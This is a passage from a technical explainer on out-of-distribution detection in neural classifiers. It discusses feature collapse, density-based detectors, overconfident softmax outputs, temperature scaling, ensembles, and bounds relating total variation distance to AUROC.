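The inequality requires a fixed choice of the input distance d, which Postels and colleagues say can be difficult to make for high-dimensional data. Depending on the choice, they say, the features may discard useful information or react too strongly to irrelevant changes. Spectral normalisation corresponds to the Euclidean distance. With that choice, even a network that satisfied the inequality perfectly would preserve pixel-by-pixel distances between images, which are a poor measure of how much two pictures differ.

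Take a black 5 × 5 image with a digit 1 drawn as a white column down the middle. Black is 0 and white is 1. Compare it with two other images:

- The same digit, shifted one pixel to the right. The two columns have no pixel in common, so ten pixels differ, and the distance is √10 ≈ 3.16.
- A minus sign, drawn as a white row across the middle. It shares one pixel with the digit, so eight pixels differ, and the distance is √8 ≈ 2.83.

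The minus sign is closer to the original 1 than the shifted 1 is. If a network preserved these distances exactly, a detector that compared features with those of the original 1 would reject the shifted 1 before it rejected the minus sign. A good digit classifier has to shrink the distance between the two 1s. The bi-Lipschitz inequality allows this but does not require it. With K_L = 0.1 and K_U = 1, the features of the shifted 1 could be 0.32 from those of the original, and the features of the minus sign 2.83. The distances could also be 3.16 for the shifted 1 and 0.28 for the minus sign.

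*Minimum-Distortion Embedding* (2021) describes Euclidean distance as a poor global measure of similarity between images but an adequate local one. Two images a small distance apart are surely similar, but two images far apart may be similar too, for example if one is a shifted or rotated copy of the other. The upper bound in the inequality keeps the features of nearby images close together, which is reasonable because those images are alike. The lower bound keeps the features of distant images apart, which is less justified because those images may also be alike.

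Designers build image networks, and alter the training images, so that predictions stay the same under changes such as shifts in position. Li and colleagues see a conflict between this aim and using the same predictions to detect those changes. The conflict is less severe for detecting new classes, because a network could ignore where an animal is in the picture and still keep what distinguishes a dog from a cat. To do this, it would need a measure of distance that already discounts position and gives weight to species, and pixel distance does neither.

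### Why not estimate the density of the images?

Because a classifier's features can lose information, one alternative is to model the training images directly and reject any input to which the model assigns a low probability density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) tested this with Glow, a generative model made of invertible steps. Glow cannot give two different images the same representation, so strict collapse is impossible.

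A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods, on average, to photographed house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to unseen CIFAR-10 images. Likelihood here is measured in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by 3,072, so lower values mean higher likelihood. The average was 3.464 for the CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for the house numbers. The difference is about 3,300 bits per image, so a detector that rejected low-density inputs would reject the CIFAR-10 images first.

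The whole distribution of likelihoods for SVHN was shifted upwards, so the result was not due to a few odd images. It also appeared when the training images were pictures of clothing and the test images were handwritten digits, and in two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder. The effect goes only one way, as a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

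Glow's log-density is the sum of two terms. The first is the log-density of the image's representation under a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The second measures how much the model stretches space around the image. For house numbers, the first term was slightly lower than for CIFAR images, as one would hope, but the second was higher by more, so their total was higher. The effect persisted in a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, so stretching is not the whole explanation. For such models, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference to the means and variances of the datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

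A Gaussian example shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent values drawn from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest when every value is zero, where it is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample. But typical samples are at a distance of about 55 from zero, and practically none are close to it. A plain grey image, with every value at the mean, would therefore get a higher density than any image the distribution produces. Images that vary less than the training data also get higher densities for the same reason.

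One response is to reject inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) does this for batches of images by measuring how far their likelihood is from the typical value. The test would reject the grey image, but it failed for a Glow model trained on photographs of faces and tested on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR batches scored as even more typical than the faces, so no threshold could reliably reject them and keep the faces. The likelihoods overlapped less in PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

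Li and colleagues object to density on more general grounds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

multiplied by the odds before anyone has seen x. A model of the training images estimates only the denominator. In their example, ID data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2), so the best detector treats larger values of x as more suspicious. The true ID density instead ranks inputs by their distance from zero, which makes −2 exactly as suspicious as 2. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ID data far to the left of zero gives a density that falls steadily as x rises, and its AUROC approaches 0.92. The worse description of the training data is the better detector.

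Density also depends on the scale used to record the data. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has density 1. The same data recorded as x² have a density of about 50 where x = 0.01 and 0.62 where x = 0.81. Likewise, storing images with a different brightness curve changes their densities and can change which images look unusual. The ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) stays the same, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor.

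Li and colleagues found a similar tension in practice. They trained different sizes of RealNVP, another invertible generative model, on faces. The versions that assigned the faces a higher likelihood were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They also fitted a Gaussian to each class in the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As they gradually replaced the fitted covariances with the identity matrix, the fit to the ID features got worse, but OOD detection improved.

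## Why does the classifier stay confident on such inputs?

A dog whose features exactly match those of a training cat has the same logits as the cat, so it gets the same softmax confidence. That confidence is usually high because, as in the linear example, training keeps widening the gap between the correct logit and the others until something else, such as weight decay, counteracts this. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the average confidence of ordinary networks on new images of the kind they were trained on, and found 0.991 for handwritten digits and 0.949 for CIFAR-10. An OOD image with the same features as a typical ID image gets a confidence in the same range.

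### When the features are only close

Real images almost never have identical features, so the argument has to cover small differences too. The gap between the logits of classes i and j is

z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · h(x) + b_i − b_j

If the OOD input has features h(x) + δ, the gap changes by (w_i − w_j) · δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this change:

|(w_i − w_j) · δ| ≤ ‖w_i − w_j‖ ‖δ‖

Suppose a network with two classes gives a training example a logit gap of 8, and ‖w_i − w_j‖ is 2. If an OOD input's features are 0.5 away from the example's, its gap differs by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1. Its gap is therefore at least 7, and its confidence is at least 1/(1 + e⁻⁷), or about 0.999.

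With K classes, if the winning logit is at least m above every other, the confidence is at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ)

For m = 7 this gives 0.992 with ten classes but only 0.52 with a thousand. A classifier with many classes therefore needs wider gaps, or a closer match between the features, to get the same guarantee.

These are worst cases, because the gap shrinks by the full amount only if δ points straight from class i towards class j. In a space of 512 features, an offset of length 0.5 in a random direction would typically change the gap by about 0.04. Offsets in some directions change neither the gaps nor the softmax output, so two inputs can have very different features and the same confidence.

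### A rule for asking for help

Suppose a system sends a photograph to a person whenever the softmax confidence is below 0.9. The cat photograph with logits 4, 0 and 1 has a confidence of 0.94, so the system labels it without help. A dog photograph with the same features also has a confidence of 0.94, so the system labels it a cat. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would send both photographs to the person, and no threshold can separate them because they have the same confidence.

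The same holds for whole groups of images. If the rule sends 5% of cats to a person, and dog features have the same distribution as cat features, it also sends 5% of dogs. The system labels the other 95 of every 100 dogs by itself, and all 95 labels are wrong.

The rule can fail even when the features match only roughly. With two classes, confidence drops below 0.9 only when the logit gap drops below log 9, about 2.2. In the example with a gap of 8 and a weight difference of 2, the features would have to move by at least 2.9 before the rule triggered a request for help.

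### High confidence without collapse

An OOD input can also get high confidence when its features are far from all the training features. Because the logits are linear in the features, moving the features a distance t in the direction of w_i − w_j widens the gap between logits i and j by t‖w_i − w_j‖. In the two-class example, an input 5 units further out in that direction has a gap of 18 and a confidence within about 0.00000002 of 1. The softmax does not lower the confidence as the features leave the region of the training data.

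The linear extractor from the earlier example behaves the same way. The training input (3, 0) has a logit of 7.75. The input (30, 0) has a logit of 77.5, so the network is even more confident about it, although it is 27 units from the nearest training input. Its feature is also ten times as large as any in training, so this is not feature collapse.

Hein and colleagues prove a general version for networks with ReLU units. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the logits are an affine function of the input, z = Vx + a. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The scaled input moves outwards along a straight line and crosses from region to region. It can never return to a convex region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one of them for good. In that region, the gap between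 classes k and l is

α (v_k − v_l) · x + a_k − a_l

where v_k is row k of V. If k is the class with the largest v_k · x, all its gaps grow without limit as α grows, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. The result holds for every x except those where two classes tie for the largest v_k · x, and these have zero volume. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling.

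This theorem concerns extrapolation and has little to do with feature collapse. The gap between two logits can't exceed ‖w_i − w_j‖ ‖h(x)‖ + |b_i − b_j|, so it can grow without limit only if the features do too. Inputs far enough along the line therefore have features far from those of every training example, and a detector that measured feature distance could find them.

The theorem also applies only to an unbounded input space, whereas the pixel values of an image lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested the construction on images anyway, multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of these scaled images fall outside the permitted range, so the researchers also projected them back into it. The CIFAR-10 network still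 had a confidence above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images. Scaling a noise image by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values above 1, so the image is mostly white once those values are cut off at 1.

In another test, Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise and searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that would raise the confidence. The average confidence on the altered images was 1.000 for all four ordinary networks they tried, although the images did not resemble anything in the training data. They did not measure features, so these images might share features with training images or might lie far beyond them in feature space.

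*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) obtains a related result by scaling a single coordinate of the input. This is closer to the errors that can occur in a table of medical measurements, such as one value entered in the wrong unit. As the coordinate grows, the input again eventually stays in one region. If V has no zero entries there, the predicted probabilities converge to fixed values. If the entries of V for that coordinate are also different for every class, the probability of one class approaches 1.

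They extend the first part to groups of networks, such as an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same data. Under the same condition on each network, four common measures of uncertainty approach fixed values as an input moves further from the training data: the largest averaged probability, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, the variance between the networks' predictions, and the mutual information between the prediction and the network's weights.

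A fixed score can still be useful if the networks disagree. If three of five networks end up certain that an input is a cat and the other two that it is a truck, the averaged probability of "cat" stays at 0.6, which is low enough to trigger the rule for asking for help. It stays at 1 if all five end up certain of "cat". Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection can succeed in theory when the networks are diverse, but point to experiments in which it was often unreliable. Their condition also fails in some places, for example where a decision boundary runs parallel to the scaled coordinate. In their two-dimensional example, V had a zero entry at about 6.3% of the points they plotted. The theorem does not cover categorical inputs, because there is no limit to take.

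### What a distance-based layer can repair

High confidence on an OOD input can thus come with features that are near the training data or far from them. The same is true of low confidence, which gives four cases:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Features near the training data** | Feature collapse. Neither distance nor confidence gives a warning. | Confidence gives a warning, but the input looks like an ambiguous ID input. |
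| **Features far from the training data** | Confident extrapolation. Distance gives a warning. | Distance and confidence both give a warning. |

A distance-based output layer can repair confident extrapolation. Hein and colleagues show how with a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here α_kl is the weight of training input x_l for class k, and γ sets how quickly the bumps fade. Far from every training input, all the logits are close to zero and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

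r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

where α is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.2 is enough.

This guarantee uses distances between inputs. If the bumps are applied to the output of a feature extractor h instead, ‖x − x_l‖ becomes ‖h(x) − h(x_l)‖, and the guarantee covers only inputs whose features are far from the bumps. If a dog image has the same features as a cat image, it is equally close to the bumps and gets the same logits.

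Mukhoti and colleagues use feature density and softmax entropy together. The entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. If an input's features have low density, the prediction should not be trusted. If the density is high, the entropy indicates whether the input is clear or ambiguous. A dog image whose features collapse onto those of a typical cat has high density and low entropy, so the method treats it as a clear photograph of a cat. If its features instead matched those of images that could be either cats or trucks, the method would wrongly treat it as an ambiguous in-distribution image, but the system could still refer it for review.

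In the experiment with digits and clothing, feature density from a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation separated the two kinds of image with an AUROC of 0.999, while softmax entropy reached only 0.83. The features contained enough information to detect the clothing, but the softmax entropies of the clothing images overlapped heavily with those of the ambiguous digits.

### Why temperature scaling does not separate them

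Temperature scaling is a common correction for networks that are too confident. After training, one chooses a single positive number T, usually with held-out ID data, and divides every logit by it before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence. In the two-class example with a logit gap of 8, T = 2 halves the gap to 4 and lowers the confidence from 0.9997 to 0.982. An OOD input with the same features has the same logits, so its confidence also falls to 0.982. The held-out data contain no dogs, so they can't be used to detect the problem.

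With two classes, temperature scaling does not change how inputs rank by confidence, whether or not their features have collapsed. Confidence depends only on the size of the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same T preserves their order. AUROC and FPR@95 therefore stay the same. A fixed threshold such as 0.9 does become stricter when T is above 1. At T = 2, it accepts the same inputs as a threshold of 0.988 would without scaling.

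With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order, by confidence, of inputs that have different logits. At T = 1, an input with logits 20, 18 and 0 has a confidence of 0.881, and one with logits 3, 0 and 0 has 0.909. At T = 2, the values are 0.731 and 0.691, so the order reverses. A well-chosen temperature can therefore help a detector, but only if the inputs it has to separate have different logits.

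The result on ReLU networks also holds under temperature scaling. For any fixed temperature T, the logit gaps divided by T still grow without limit along the line, so the confidence approaches 1, only further out.

### Confidence where there are no training data

In regions without training examples, a network's prediction depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with five softmax networks trained on the same one-dimensional data with two labels. Both labels occur around −4 and 4, so inputs there are ambiguous. The interval from −2 to 2 is out-of-distribution (OOD).

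The softmax entropy was high in the ambiguous regions, as it should be. Between −2 and 2, where there was no data, the networks disagreed in their predictions, and a single network's entropy could be anywhere from low to high. One therefore could not tell from a single network's entropy whether an input came from this region.

Suppose an ensemble's averaged predictions for two inputs have the same entropy, but its networks disagree more about the first input. At least one network must then have lower entropy on the first input than the networks have on average on the second. This is because the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual networks plus the mutual information, which measures how much they disagree. With the same total and more disagreement, the first input must have a lower average entropy, and at least one network must be at or below that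 average.

For example, every network in an ensemble might give a familiar but ambiguous input probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, which is an entropy of 0.69. On an OOD input, half the networks might give 0.99 to one label and half to the other. The averaged prediction is again 0.5 and 0.5, but each network's entropy is only 0.056, so each is far more confident about the OOD input than about the familiar one.

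The ensemble detects the OOD input here because its networks extrapolate differently. If every network mapped dogs to the features of confidently classified cats, they would all predict "cat" and the mutual information would be close to zero. Mukhoti and colleagues mention a milder case of this in two-dimensional data shaped like two interlocking crescents. Ensembles are known to do poorly there because the data are so simple that all the networks generalise similarly.

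### Measurements on images and text

Li and colleagues found confident errors in image classifiers of several sizes. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to distinguish cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The distribution of its confidence scores on dogs overlapped entirely with the distribution on trucks. The pictures clearly showed dogs, so mislabelled images do not explain the result.

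A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, failed similarly when trained on ImageNet and tested on striped textures from a collection of texture photographs. Their confidences on the striped images were indistinguishable from those on ImageNet photographs, and detectors based on the logits did about as well as chance. In a plot of the ResNet-50's features, some of the striped images lay far from the decision boundary, which is consistent with either collapse onto a class or confident extrapolation beyond it.

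Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, each trained on ImageNet or fitted to it after other training, on three sets of OOD images. Softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and three other scores computed from the logits also averaged above 60%. Larger networks with more varied training did better. On photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, a ResNet-18 accepted 83% of the OOD images, while the largest transformer, trained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%.

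Li and colleagues attribute these errors to low uncertainty on the OOD images, but networks can have an FPR@95 of 66.5% without being highly confident about two thirds of those images. The threshold must be low enough to accept 95% of ID images, including the hard ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and the networks are less confident about these, which lowers the threshold. Hein and colleagues report a clear example on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. Their ordinary network had an average confidence of 0.751 on CIFAR-100 and only 0.570 on the house numbers in SVHN, yet it accepted 86.5% of the house numbers at the 95% threshold. Confidence often falls on unfamiliar images, as it did here, but the drop was too small to separate them from the ID images.

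Training a network to have low confidence on noise lowers its confidence on some OOD images but not others. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training of a CIFAR-10 network, altered them to raise its confidence as much as possible, and penalised that confidence. Average confidence on such noise fell from 1.000 to 0.112, and on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100 photographs, it was 0.764 both before and after. Overlapping features would produce this result, since a network cannot lower its confidence on a CIFAR-100 photograph that has the same features as a CIFAR-10 image without also lowering it on the CIFAR-10 image. But the penalty applied only to noise, so training may have left confidence on the photographs unchanged even if their features were distinct.

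Li and colleagues also tested a text classifier, a BART language model trained on Multi-NLI. Each example in this dataset is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier was 96.3% accurate on ID data. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, four scores based on the logits had an FPR@95 between 82.6% and 88.4% in their table, although they give it as above 92% in the main text.

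On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, the FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, which is no better than chance and apparently the worst result. It may not be a failure, however, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. Each caption pair therefore has a correct answer among the network's classes, unlike a dog given to a classifier of cars and trucks. If the network labels the caption pairs correctly, its confidence is justified and it has generalised successfully.

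## How can one tell whether features have collapsed, and at which layer?

A detector that computes its score from the features can miss dogs for two reasons. The dogs' features may overlap with the cats', so that no score could separate them, or the features may differ in a way the detector does not use. Both produce a low AUROC, but only the overlap is feature collapse.

In Li and colleagues' experiment with cats, aeroplanes and trucks, the ResNet-18 labelled 95% of the ID images correctly, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. They also plotted the features along the two directions in which they vary most, and the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. Collapse is the most likely explanation. But the plot leaves out 510 of the 512 directions, and a large difference in only one of them can barely change the Mahalanobis distance.

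Suppose the ID features vary independently in all 512 directions, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, and the OOD features differ only by a shift of 3 in one direction. A score that used only this direction would have an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from all 512 directions. For ID inputs, the sum averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the shift adds only 9 on average, so the AUROC is about 0.58, even though the features contain nearly all the information a detector needs.

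A low AUROC is evidence of collapse only if the OOD images differ from the in-distribution images. If the OOD set were a second batch of ordinary cat photographs, every detector would score about 0.5 even though the feature extractor had lost nothing. Dogs do differ from cats, and a network trained on both can separate them, so when dogs are the OOD set, the question is whether the features preserve that difference.

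### A ceiling on every score

The total variation distance between the ID and OOD feature distributions, written TV from here on, limits the AUROC as well as the FPR@95. No score computed from the features can have an AUROC above

1 − (1 − TV)²/2

If TV is 0.2, the ceiling is 1 − 0.8²/2 = 0.68. The ceiling is 0.5 when the two distributions are identical and 1 only when they do not overlap.

At any given threshold, the detector rejects every input whose features fall in some region. If that region contains a share f of the ID inputs and a share t of the OOD inputs, the two shares differ by at most TV, so t is at most f + TV. Moving the threshold traces a curve of t against f in the unit square, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. The curve cannot enter the corner where t would exceed f + TV, which is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. The ceiling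 on the AUROC is therefore 1 − (1 − TV)²/2.

The following example reaches the ceiling. Suppose that 20% of dogs have features no cat has, 20% of cats have features no dog has, and the features of the remaining 80% have the same distribution in both groups. The best detector ranks the distinctive dogs as most unusual and the distinctive cats as least unusual. Given a random dog and a random cat, it orders them correctly if the dog is distinctive, which has probability 0.2, or if only the cat is, which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In the remaining 64% of cases, neither is distinctive and the order is right half the time. The total probability of a correct ordering is therefore 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.68.

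The best possible AUROC is also at least (1 + TV)/2, or 0.6 when TV is 0.2, because a detector that rejected only the region where the two probabilities differ most would achieve that score.

Turned round, the ceiling shows what a measured AUROC reveals about the overlap:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

An AUROC of 0.99 is possible only if TV is at least 0.86. The AUROC of 0.537 for dogs requires a TV of only 0.04, so the true TV could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. A high AUROC therefore rules out heavy overlap, but even an AUROC near 0.5 does not establish it.

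A practical way to estimate the total variation (TV) distance from a sample of features is to train a classifier to tell the two collections apart and test it on new examples. Counting exact matches doesn't work, because real feature vectors almost never match.

### The linear oracle

Li and colleagues took this approach with four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two sizes of vision transformer. They used three sets of OOD images:

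- ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the network's thousand classes, taken from the larger collection that ImageNet belongs to;
- Textures, a set of close-up photographs of surfaces;
- iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals.

For each network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish features of ID images from features of OOD images, and measured its AUROC on held-out features. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples that a real detector would not have. On the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate ID from OOD features.

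They then used the oracle to break down the error of the Mahalanobis distance. The gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 is the error from indistinguishable features. To estimate the error from irrelevant directions, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC on that OOD set. The improvement in AUROC over using all directions is the error from irrelevant ones.

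Suppose, as a made-up example, that the Mahalanobis distance scores 0.75 with all directions and 0.87 with the selected ones, and the oracle scores 0.90. Of the total error of 0.25, 0.10 comes from indistinguishable features (1 − 0.90), 0.12 from irrelevant directions (0.87 − 0.75), and 0.03 from other causes (0.90 − 0.87).

In the real networks, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Irrelevant directions accounted for a large part of the error on Textures and iNaturalist. Much of the apparent collapse in these networks is therefore due to the detector giving weight to the wrong directions.

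The useful directions depend on the OOD set. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions that Li and colleagues found with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist images considerably worse. One therefore cannot choose the directions without knowing which unfamiliar images will appear. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two methods designed to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data, improved the ResNets' detection of ImageNet-OOD images, but they made little difference to the vision transformers' detection or made it worse.

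The 10-point gain may overstate how much knowing the OOD data helps. Principal component analysis discards the directions with the least variation, which are the ones the Mahalanobis distance weights most per unit of distance. Dropping them might therefore help even if the directions were chosen without OOD images. Consistent with this, detection on ImageNet features improved when Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix, which also reduces the weight of low-variation directions. Selecting the same number of directions using only ID features would separate the two effects.

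Scores computed from the logits waste information too. For the ResNet-50, Li and colleagues list the FPR@95 of the softmax confidence and of the largest logit:

| OOD images | Softmax confidence | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| iNaturalist | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |

Adding the same number to every logit changes the largest logit but not the softmax, so the softmax confidence does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Using that level evidently helps on Textures, where it reduces the share of accepted OOD images by almost 12 points, but it makes detection slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. Both columns use the same logits, so collapse cannot explain the difference between them.

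Ambiguous ID images can also make a logit score fail. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with only the ImageNet photographs that have more than one correct label, the AUROC was about 0.6.

### Is the oracle's error irreducible?

Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 an irreducible error, and argue that no detection method can lower it. That is true only if the oracle is the best possible classifier of these features. A linear classifier can fail to separate features that a nonlinear one would separate.

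If three training classes of equal size have features at the corners of an equilateral triangle, as under complete neural collapse, an unseen class such as dogs could have all its features at the centre. A linear score at the centre is the average of its values at the corners. This average can exceed at most two of the three corner values, so no linear score can separate dogs from the training classes with an AUROC above 2/3. The distance to the nearest corner separates them perfectly. A linear oracle would therefore give an irreducible error of at least a third, even though the dogs' features have not collapsed onto those of the training classes.

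Apart from sampling error, the linear oracle's error is therefore an upper limit on the error of the best detector. A small neural network trained on the same ID and OOD features might get closer to the best detector's error. A linear classifier is much more flexible in hundreds of dimensions than in a plane, so the gap may be small, but measuring it would require a nonlinear oracle.

The oracle can also hide collapse, because it compares the OOD images with all the ID classes at once. Suppose the OOD images are dogs, whose features have exactly the same distribution as those of cats, and the ID images are one third cats, one third aeroplanes and one third trucks. An oracle could learn to give catlike images high OOD scores. It would rank every dog above every aeroplane and truck but could only guess between a dog and a cat, which gives an AUROC of 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83. This detector is nearly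 useless, because to accept 95% of ID images it can reject only 15% of cats. It therefore also rejects only 15% of dogs, which gives an FPR@95 of 85%.

The effect grows with the number of classes. If the OOD images had exactly the features of one of a thousand equally common classes, the same strategy would score 0.9995. To detect this kind of collapse, one can compare OOD images only with ID images assigned the same label, such as dogs classified as cats with correctly classified cats. The upper bound from total variation distance then applies to those two groups, and it is 0.5 if their features overlap completely.

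Both problems affect how to read the result for the largest network that Li and colleagues tested. This was a vision transformer trained on 142 million images with DINOv2, a method that learns without labels. Li and colleagues attribute an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD to indistinguishable features. They also report that, as network size increases, networks are extremely slow to gain features that distinguish these images.

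An error of 5% corresponds to an oracle AUROC of 0.95. If no classifier could do better, the total variation distance (TV) would be between 0.68 and 0.90, so most of the OOD distribution would not overlap with the ID distribution. The overlap could be smaller if a nonlinear classifier would separate more of the images. But some OOD classes could have collapsed entirely onto particular ImageNet classes without adding much to the 5% error.

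An oracle can also learn differences between the ID and OOD images that have nothing to do with what the images show. If the OOD photographs were sharper or more heavily compressed, it could separate the two sets without any feature that distinguishes new classes from old. Such differences are less likely with ImageNet-OOD than with Textures or iNaturalist, because ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet come from the same larger collection, so the results on ImageNet-OOD are more informative.

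### Density histograms

A simpler test, which needs no OOD images for fitting, compares histograms of feature density for ID and OOD images, as Mukhoti and colleagues did with digits and clothing. They point out that if the two histograms share no values, no OOD image in the test has the same features as an ID image in the test. This rules out strict collapse, but only for the images tested.

Mukhoti and colleagues add in a footnote that the histograms can overlap even when features have not collapsed. Apart from coincidences in density, this can happen because the density model is wrong. They fit a single Gaussian to the features of each class. If the features of a class lie on a ring, the fitted Gaussian peaks in the empty middle, where its density is about 2.7 times its density on the ring. An OOD input with features in the middle would then get a higher density than any training example,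 even though no training example has features near it.

A histogram can also make an overlap look larger than it is. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute a VGG-16's overlapping densities for digits and clothing to feature collapse, but the network still had an AUROC of 0.89. That AUROC requires a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two feature distributions, so less than half of each can have overlapped with the other. Some of the clothing may well have collapsed onto digits, but not all of it.

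### Where in the network is the difference lost?

Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output (in a ResNet, this holds for each block together with its residual connection). Processing cannot make two distributions easier to distinguish in principle, so the total variation distance (TV) between them cannot rise from one layer to the next. The ceiling on AUROC is therefore highest for the image and lowest for the logits.

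The AUROC of an actual detector need not follow this pattern. In pixels, the difference between a cat and a dog is spread over thousands of numbers that also depend on pose, lighting and background. A later layer may express it in a few directions that a simple score can use. So detection may improve through the early layers, then get worse near the end as the network discards what it does not need for its own classes. The 2019 method that detects OOD images from an early layer of a ResNet takes advantage of this.

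*The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) measures how unusual an input is at any chosen layer i. If z_i is the output of that layer, the epistemic uncertainty is

−log p(z_i)

where p is a density fitted to the layer's outputs. The paper names feature collapse as a practical problem for this approach but does not try to prevent it in its main experiments, partly because prevention means changing how the network trains. It still reports that density in the deeper layers gives uncertainty about as well calibrated as that of a deep ensemble, along with good OOD detection.

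Mukhoti and colleagues are more critical of this method. They quote an AUROC of 74% for it on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and suggest feature collapse as one possible cause. But in their own experiments on the same datasets, the softmax entropy of an ordinary Wide ResNet reached 94.4%. Since the softmax is computed from the features, that network's features must have had a TV of at least 0.67. The two results come from different networks, so they do not show what went wrong in the first, but an AUROC of 74% from a density estimate is weak evidence that the features of the SVHN images had collapsed.

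Jimenez and Katzfuss choose the layer systematically, with a method they call probabilistic skip connections. It works on a network that somebody has already trained, and selects a layer using two measurements on ID data. The first is the ratio

Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_T)

where Σ_W is the covariance of a layer's outputs around their class means, Σ_T is their covariance around the overall mean, and Tr adds up the variances in all directions. The ratio is close to 1 when the classes are hardly separated compared with their spread, and it falls to 0 under complete neural collapse. Jimenez and Katzfuss treat a layer as collapsed when the ratio is below 0.2. With two equally common classes and a single feature, that is the value one gets when the class means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, since 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

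The other measurement is the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each validation image to the class whose mean is nearest at that layer. Among the layers with a ratio above 0.2, the method selects the one with the highest accuracy. If the ratio is very close to the cut-off, the method combines the layers on either side.

In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio fell below 0.2 well before the last layer, but several of the layers before that point already classified about as accurately as the last one. The layers that Jimenez and Katzfuss selected had ratios of 0.28 in this network, 0.73 in a Wide ResNet trained on the same images, and 0.28 in a ResNet-18 and 0.26 in a VGG-16, both trained on digits. Nearest-class-mean accuracy at these layers was between 0.95 and 0.99.

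Intermediate layers have far more outputs than the last one. For the ResNet-50, a full covariance matrix at the selected layer would be 131,072 by 131,072 and take up nearly 70 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore ignore correlations between channels and compress the outputs to a much shorter vector. They then fit a Gaussian to each class, reject inputs with low density, and train a new linear classifier on the compressed vector to make the predictions.

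One detection test used digits as the in-distribution data and clothing as the out-of-distribution data. For VGG-16, density in the last features had an AUROC of 0.93, while density at the selected layer had an AUROC of 1.0 after rounding. For ResNet-18, the AUROC was 0.99 in both cases, so selecting a layer could hardly improve detection.

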